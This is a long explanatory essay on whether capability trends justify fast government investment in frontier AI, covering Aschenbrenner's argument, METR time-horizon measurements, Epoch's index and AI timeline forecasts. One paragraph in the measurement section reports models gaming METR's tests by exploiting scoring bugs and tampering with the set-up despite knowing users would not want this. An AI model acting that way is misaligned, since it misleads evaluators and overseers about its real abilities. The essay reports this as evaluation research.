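# Arguments for and against rapid investment in frontier AI as a response to capability trends

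## The argument that capability trends call for fast investment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, answer questions and work on problems in many fields. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop them, and researchers inside and outside those companies track how quickly the models improve. Many analysts and officials conclude from these measurements that governments should quickly put more money, computing power and political effort behind frontier AI.

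The argument from rising test scores to a government policy also depends on several claims about the future, economics, war, and what governments can change. Understanding these claims requires some background on how companies make AI models and what people mean by investing in them.

### How developers train a frontier model

A model produces each answer through a very long calculation involving billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model to find good values for these numbers. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next word or word fragment (a token). The computer then measures how far off the prediction was and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have improved it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then refine the model with worked examples and scored tasks, a stage called post-training.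 According to heise online, in *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly look to this later stage for improvements.

All of this is arithmetic, and compute is the word for the amount of it (and, loosely, for the chips that do it). Engineers use a rule of thumb for the first stage of training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives about 10^26 operations. The largest training runs probably passed that size in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley in England. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* repeats the estimate and the experts' explanation that recent progress came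 from more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets.

Nvidia's H100, so widely used that analysts count other chips in "H100-equivalents", does about 10^15 operations a second at top speed. A hundred thousand of them would need about twelve days for such a run, and longer in practice because no data centre keeps its chips at top speed. Post-training, failed experiments and answering users all need additional compute.

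Compute matters here because developers have repeatedly found that larger models trained on more data do better, and by roughly predictable amounts. This is unusual in research; nobody can say, for example, how much nearer a cure for cancer would be if the research budget doubled. A company that doubles its compute has a fair idea of what it will get, although it can predict the model's average error much better than which new skills will appear. Money can therefore buy AI capability, up to a point, so discussions of capability trends quickly turn to spending.

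### What people mean by investment

People in this debate use "investment" to mean private capital spending, public money, or policies that make private building easier. They often switch between these meanings without noticing.

Private companies already invest heavily in capital, meaning lasting assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five American companies expect to make as much as $828 billion of these investments in 2026. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) at most $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta at most $145 billion, while SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, could spend as much as $88 billion. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. Some of the $828 billion has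 nothing to do with AI, but *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times) notes that most of the spending by the four largest companies does, and that these four now spend about three times what they spent two years ago. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to spend on data centres, leases and energy in the years ahead.

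Public money is harder to add up, partly because much of it moves through institutions that are part public and part commercial. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress, cites the state-owned Bank of China, which has committed $140 billion to China's AI build-out. Grants, government purchases, cheap loans and ministry-owned computing centres would also count.

Policies that ease private building cost the treasury much less. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a single training cluster may soon need as much as 5 gigawatts of power, the output of several nuclear plants, and building on that scale in the United States requires many permits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed that the federal government lease Defense and Energy Department land for data centres, which would spare developers state and local zoning. It also wants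 one broad environmental review to replace many separate ones, and federal pressure on utilities to connect projects that are critical for national security. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) similarly argued that America would keep its position in frontier AI only if it built clean power quickly and at scale. It added that this must happen without raising costs for consumers. Policies that ease building may still raise other customers' electricity bills, or take away residents' say over what is built next door.

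The distinction matters because evidence for one kind of investment may not support another. If a company expects to earn back what it spends on chips, it has a good reason to buy them, but that expectation gives taxpayers no reason to buy more and even raises the question of why they would need to.

### The six premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The capabilities of the best AI models rise on a trend that researchers can measure.
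2. The trend will continue for years.
3. More capable AI brings great economic and military value.
4. A country that is early or ahead captures that value, or averts a loss.
5. Government action now can change who is ahead, or when.
6. The gain exceeds the cost and the added risk.

Therefore governments should invest in frontier AI, and fast.

Someone can accept premise 1, which is about the past, and still doubt premise 2, which is about the future. A child's height, measured every birthday, follows a clear trend, but that is no reason to expect the child to grow to three metres. Whether the AI trend is similar depends on what drives it and how long those drivers can continue, so a good argument for premise 2 has to cover chips, power, money and research as well as the curve itself.

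Premise 3 includes both economic and military value, but premise 4 applies to them differently. A hospital in Portugal gets most of the benefit of a good medical model by paying for it, whoever made it. Military strength is relative, so a better weapon is worth a lot to a country mainly when its rivals lack it. The case for being ahead is therefore easier to make for defence than for ordinary economic growth, where proponents must also explain why buying from the leader is not good enough.

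One such reason is the risk of depending on Chinese technology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a precedent in a joint congressional report on Chinese AI models. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE after the House intelligence committee warned against it in 2012, because the equipment was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The committee chairmen fear a repeat with Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. They found that these models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The report's first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative".

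That is a case for investment, but a slightly odd one for frontier investment, because the customers in question chose models that were not the most capable available. A country could have the best model in the world and still lose this market on price, so anyone who uses premise 4 needs to say what the country is supposed to be ahead in.

Much of the support for "fast" in the conclusion comes from how long it takes to build things. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of AI forecasts, reports that buyers of the largest gas turbines were facing waits of up to six years. If power plants take that long while models improve every year, a government that waits for certainty will act too late to matter. This seems to me the best reason to hurry that does not depend on a rival. But the same backlog counts against premise 5. The turbine makers had sold their output through 2027,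 so more government money may raise the price of the same turbines, or change which buyers get them first, while adding very little power.

Premise 6 requires weighing the case for fast investment against its cost and added risk. The cost includes whatever else the money and electricity could have done, and the added risk includes harm from models that developers release or connect to important systems before they understand them. A person could accept the first five premises and still reject the conclusion because of premise 6. The type of investment also matters, because quicker permits can satisfy premise 6 with much weaker versions of premises 4 and 5 than a public programme worth hundreds of billions would need.

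### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, until OpenAI fired him that April. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, reports his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, pointed out that the fund makes him an interested party and that his view of AGI was a minority one in the industry at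 the time.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from premises 1 and 2. He extended the recent growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system would then take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, producing superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than any person. The prospect of superintelligence lets him present AI in premise 3 as the most powerful weapon ever made rather than a very useful product. He argued that a lead of a year or two in such a weapon, perhaps of months, would settle any military contest.

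Getting there would take trillions of dollars of investment in chips, data centres and power before 2030, and American electricity production would have to grow by tens of percent. He expected private companies to fund much of this as their AI revenue grew. He also thought China could compete by building faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms.

The chapter *The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will run some form of AGI effort on the model of the wartime atomic bomb programme. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power. The chapter argues that this need not mean nationalisation, and compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

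He insists that his main claim in this chapter is descriptive, that the project will happen whether or not it is a good idea. His recommendation follows from a much shorter remark, that if the project is inevitable then "earlier seems better", since officials will need a couple of years to prepare. He also offers reasons that don't depend on inevitability. He argues that private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies by themselves, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so dangerous. These reasons support government security and control, but they are much weaker support for the claim that public money would add to what companies spend anyway. If the laboratories are as vulnerable to theft as he says, some of the benefit of extra spending on training without extra security would go to China.

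He treats premise 6 more carefully than his reputation as an accelerator suggests. *Situational Awareness* argues that a lead is valuable partly because it gives the leader time to check that its systems are safe. A country two years ahead could delay by six months during the most dangerous period to do this, whereas a country two months ahead would have no margin and would race on. He rejects an indefinite pause, and he thinks a treaty would be unstable because any party could gain a huge edge by secretly breaking it.

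The obvious objection is that American acceleration may provoke China to accelerate too. The gap may then not widen at all, and both countries may end up in the close race that Aschenbrenner considers the worst case. He replies that China will mobilise anyway once the capabilities are plain to see. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a factual question, how far China's effort depends on America's, and Aschenbrenner asserts his answer more than he argues for it.

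He admits in *Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter, that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong, and says he is describing the most likely of a wide range of scenarios. Readers have also found that parts of his argument can hold without the rest. The review *The Leopold Model* disagrees with much of the essay series but endorses tighter security at the laboratories whether or not the rest of the argument holds. It says he is mostly right about electric power if reaching AGI requires ever larger clusters, which the reviewer doubts, but that America badly needs permitting reform in any case.

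### Who argues for and against

AI companies, including Anthropic, have the most direct stake of any proponents, and they often ask for land, permits and grid connections. American security bodies base their case on rivalry with China. They include the House committees and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the AI "tech stack", the layers of technology from chips up to applications. Europe is already behind, and its advocates of competitiveness mostly fear lasting dependence on American and Chinese suppliers.

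Sceptics about trends attack premise 2. A critic in Lawfare, for example, found several "load-bearing leaps of faith" under Aschenbrenner's forecast. Sceptics about races think that governments that talk and spend as if they were in a race help to create one, leaving everybody less time for safety. Sceptics about public spending ask what taxpayers could add to a private boom of this size, and whether they would want to own a share of it. The Business Times notes in *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* that the railways of the 1840s and the fibre-optic networks of the 1990s transformed the economy, but mostly did not make money for the early investors who had paid for them.

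## How capability trends are measured

Premise 1, the claim that the capabilities of the best models rise on a measurable trend, requires a scale that stays useful for years, and most AI tests do not. Researchers usually score models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Models do badly at first, improve quickly and then get nearly everything right. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, has reached that stage. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93% on it, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a better model has almost no room to score higher. Researchers then write a harder exam, but nobody knows how many points on the old exam one point on the new exam is worth, so they cannot combine scores from the two exams into one trend line.

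*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of measuring tasks by how long they take human experts. The paper came from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do by themselves. Every task takes some length of time, and one that takes an expert a day is presumably harder than one that takes a minute, so very easy and very hard tests can share one scale. METR could therefore put GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as models that write whole programs.

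### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given probability. METR reports time horizons for 50% and 80% probabilities of success.

The current version of the calculation starts with 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Tasks between these extremes might require writing a working function or training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

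METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the task length is the cube root of the product of those times, or two hours. These people have never seen the project, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the code.

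Next, the model attempts every task several times, with tools for running code and a limit on how much it may compute. METR's public descriptions give six or eight attempts per task. An analyst then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the task length:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, and h and β are the values that make the curve match the model's passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes success fall more steeply as tasks get longer. Solving the same equation for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

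Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of almost exactly 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a gentle slope, with a β of about 0.6. The curve gives the model a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task, compared with 50% on a 12-hour one. Because the two horizons differ by a factor of about ten, "Opus 4.6 can do 12-hour tasks" and "Opus 4.6 can do one-hour tasks" are both fair descriptions of the same results, depending on the success rate required.

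A time horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a person, though people often take it for the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person does. A 50% horizon reflects an average success rate across tasks, and a model's success rate can differ widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

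### What the measurements show

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. At that rate, the best models could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long each year (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3).

In January 2026 METR published a revised suite that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161), which means the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 35 and a 131-day doubling time by about 330, so the choice of period matters a great deal for investment planning.

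Some of the faster growth came from the new tasks rather than the models. With the old suite, the doubling time for the same period and nearly the same models was 165 days, or growth of about 4.6 times a year. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

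The first five rows below are METR's January 2026 estimates. Understanding AI gives the interval for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
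| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

A curve-fitting mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026, made the January figures for the newest models somewhat too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had penalised steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

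### How far to trust the scale

The intervals in the table widen towards the bottom because METR ran short of hard tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and only five take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. For a model that passes most of the suite, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which sometimes gives odd results. When METR's analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The horizon fell because the curve no longer had to stay flat to allow for a few mistakes on easy tasks.

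The figures for how long tasks take people are also rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the times across the whole suite are expert estimates. METR found that only about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's attempt to remove this noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though the analyst considered the correction very uncertain.

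A few tasks can also change a result substantially. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell, and that METR had published their topics. A developer could train on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally. METR tested a related concern by excluding the tasks whose full text is public. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models' horizons hardly changed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of those tasks contain.

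METR reported in June 2025 that recent models had cheated on its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring programs or tampering with the set-up to get impossibly high scores, even though the same models acknowledged, when asked, that users would not want this. METR's staff now search the runs for cheating, by software and by hand, and several people review each suspicious run before deciding how to score it. Longer tasks give models more opportunities to cheat, so a strong model's published time horizon depends partly on how much cheating the reviewers catch.

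Most of these errors in the human times affect the height of the trend line more than its slope. If every human time were wrong by a factor of two, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of two and the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. An error as large as the typical difference between testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The slope could still be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

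METR assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that the line was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for models than a 2-minute one. A model that went from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising evenly on tasks of several days or weeks, which matter most for the economic claims in premise 3.

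### METR's measurements since mid-2026

METR stopped adding models to the original graph after Mythos in May 2026. In April, it had already reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software. It found that models could complete some coding jobs that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026) proposed measuring AI capability in money instead of time. Its example was the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. On a small budget, an AI agent may find improvements more cheaply than a person. As the budget grows, the agent runs out of good ideas, and METR calls the budget at which human labour becomes better value the expenditure horizon. People in the contest needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement. The Decoder's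 *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. METR had tested models only up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though stronger ones were already on sale.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) brought back the time horizon measure in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that capabilities kept growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. It also says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers considered none of the designs useful. They rated the best recent models,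 such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, the scored practice that models get in post-training. This method is easy to apply where a program can check the answer and hard where the answer is a matter of judgement, such as which research idea to pursue. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for checkable work. There is good evidence that models' judgement is improving, but no reliable estimate of how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects the rate to remain hard to establish.

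### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, avoids human times altogether. Its index borrows from the statistics of school exams. Two pupils who sat different papers can still be compared if enough other pupils sat both, because those others reveal which paper was harder. The index does the same with models and benchmarks. In the simplest version of the method, each model has an ability, each test item has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

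log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and at two units higher, 88%. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. When models score near the top of one benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one without starting again. Because the index draws on many benchmarks, a flaw in any one of them has less effect on the result.

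The index's units have no meaning outside it, whereas anyone can picture a two-hour task. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Lewis (2026) raises this objection to benchmarks in general. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show how much better, because a small gain in score may be a huge gain in real ability, or the reverse. If that is right, "twice as fast" has no clear meaning when applied to capability. Measuring tasks by the time they take humans was meant to solve this, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found suggests that it does so only in part.

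Still, the two methods agree better than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian calculated ability scores from METR's results without using human time, and once rescaled, the scores fell almost exactly on METR's published line. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, adds that growth in Epoch's index sped up in early 2024, at about the same time as growth in time horizons. The methods agree less well about Mythos. It scored above the top of METR's scale, but Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it is not far above the trend on Epoch's broader index. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR itself used Epoch's index to estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

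### From test scores to real work

Marcus also objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR tests only software work. The first objection affects the length of the horizon more than its trend, since the 80% horizon is much shorter but has grown at about the same pace. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure the 99% horizon. On the second objection, METR examined nine benchmarks in 2025, in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found generally similar rates of improvement but very different horizons.

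The more serious complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways they differ from real jobs: a program does the scoring, nobody has to deal with other people or agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their tasks out of 16, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score at least 9. METR concedes much of this. Success rates dropped substantially when its staff judged models' code as a whole instead of only running the automatic tests, because working code often had poor formatting or too few tests of its own.

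In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that the trend itself fails on real work. He relies on data about AI use by staff at OpenAI and Google. The 80%-success time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict, so the gap between tests and real work was widening. This is better evidence than a list of ways in which tests are artificial. But employees choose which jobs to hand over, and they may well hand over harder and vaguer ones as models improve, which would keep the success rate down even as ability rises. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend.

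*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids both the tidy tasks and the shifting choice of jobs. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often judges found the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. METR had by then estimated GPT-5's time horizon at more than two hours, so the sceptics were right that AI could get impressive test results and still fail at nearly all paid work.

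Thirteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, with Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. If gains on tests did not carry over to real work, the figure would still be close to 2.5%. The general claim that better scores do not carry over is therefore no longer tenable, although the carry-over came late and remains incomplete. Even the best model still falls short of the professional on most projects. Freelance projects also come with a brief and end in something the client can inspect, so they are much better defined than deciding what a company or laboratory should work on next. The index can't be used to settle Naam's question about speed, because it has no unit of task length to compare with METR's. But a government that dismissed the test trends in 2025 because agents failed at freelance work would have been badly out of date a year later.

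## How trends become forecasts, and how the forecasts have fared

Premise 2, the claim that the trend will continue for years, is a forecast. Forecasters can extend a measured curve, build a model of what drives progress, or ask informed people for dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviews all three methods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues consider it well established that compute is growing and that forecasters' dates for AGI have moved earlier over the past five years, but they rate any specific date as poorly established.

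### Extending a curve

Aschenbrenner reached "AGI by 2027" by counting the orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, by which effective compute was growing. Effective compute combines the amount of compute in a training run with the efficiency of the training method. If a company uses ten times as much compute and its researchers also find a method that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, effective compute grows a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner estimated that compute and better methods each add about half an order of magnitude a year.

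He then translated effective compute into ability. By his count, effective compute grew by about five orders of magnitude from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which raised models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He expected roughly five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and therefore another jump of the same size, to near the level of a good researcher. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for giving a model tools, memory and time to think so that it works like a remote employee rather than a chatbot.

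The estimates of compute growth have held up. Sarma and colleagues put the growth of training compute at four to six times a year since 2010, which is 0.6 to 0.8 orders of magnitude and slightly faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. The inference from compute to ability is much weaker. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that high-school students could do many jobs that GPT-4 could not, while GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter and most students could not, so placing both on a single scale obscures more than it shows. Kannegieter also argued that language models could not reason, citing a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024. By February 2026 the best model scored about 85% on a harder successor to that test. The claim about reasoning has held up poorly, but the objection to the scale is still a good one,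 because nobody has shown that an order of magnitude of compute corresponds to a fixed number of school years.

Time horizons can be projected without comparing models to students in different school years. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Reaching a one-month horizon would therefore take log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, this would take about 490 days, until June 2027. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take until April 2028.

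The forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the pace. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, and for its 80% horizon.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Work-month reached, doubling every 129 days | Work-month reached, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (central estimate) | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 5 hours (low end) | November 2027 | around the end of 2028 |
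| 66 hours (high end) | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 70 minutes (80% success) | August 2028 | April 2030 |

Every row starts from the same model on the same tests, but the forecast dates run from mid-2026 to 2030. Two of those dates have passed, and METR can't say whether the forecasts came true because its original test suite does not measure reliably above 16 hours.

### The model behind AI 2027

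All these calculations assume a constant doubling time, but *AI 2027*, the best-known AI forecast of recent years, does not. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents improve gradually through 2026, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The scenario includes an arms race with China and an American government that pulls the AI companies into something like a defence-contractor relationship. The American vice president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview about competition with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on a Guardian story.

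The story rested on a timelines model that estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". The estimate came partly from extending METR's time horizons, and partly from estimating when models would master a benchmark of AI research tasks and adding time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work. Better coders would then speed up the research that led to the next milestone. The authors ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a range of dates.

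One of the curves they used was superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling from 12 hours takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work-month in April 2027, only two months sooner than on the constant pace. It reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours in January 2028, eight months sooner. In August 2029 it exceeds any finite length, because the doubling times add up to 129 ÷ 0.1 = 1,290 days.

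That final date does not depend on where the horizon starts. An AI that could only do one-minute tasks in February 2026 would reach an unlimited horizon on the same day. The pseudonymous blogger titotal raised this objection in a June 2025 critique, and also complained that the historical data gave little reason to prefer this curve and that the published description did not always match the code. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasting model's makers, accepted some of the corrections but defended the curve's shape. He argued that people can work on projects of any length, so the horizon of an AI that matches them must be unlimited, and an ordinary exponential never becomes infinite.

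Lifland's argument shows that the curve must bend upwards at some time before AGI, but it gives no reason to expect the bend this decade. The choice between an exponential and a superexponential therefore rested mostly on the modellers' judgement, and it moved the forecast dates a lot.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group published a new model with more detailed limits on power, data centres and chips. Its representative dates moved to May 2031 for AI that develops software almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the group's scenario, and that its estimates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. The group had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, which can be much earlier than the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

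In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which Zvi places several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Many forecasters brought their dates forward, including the AI Futures Project. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the Project considers it more likely. Eleven months earlier, the Project had not expected even automated coding, an easier milestone, until 2031. Zvi explains that when growth is exponential, a small change in its acceleration can move the date dramatically.

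The same sensitivity affects older models. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when a company could afford a training run that matched the computation of a human brain. Her median estimate was about 2050. Analysts using the same approach with newer figures for compute and efficiency get about 2030. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that the link between brain-sized compute and AGI is an assumption. They also criticise the field for relying on models built by single teams, which outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce or stress-test. Several rival institutions would look for mistakes in a central bank's inflation model, whereas the check on AI 2027 came largely from one unaffiliated blogger.

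### Asking experts and superforecasters

Surveys leave the choice of a curve to the respondents. In the largest series, AI researchers give pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone, such as "a 50% chance by 2040". Analysts fit a smooth distribution to each person's answers and then combine thousands of these distributions. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps require judgement calls, so a survey's headline year depends partly on the analysts' choices.

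The wording of the question matters far more. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Asked when all human labour would be fully automated, the same population gave 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of this gap to the second question also asking about use in the economy, but 69 years seems a long time for companies not to adopt machines that do everything better. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey.

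The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of predicting world events). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

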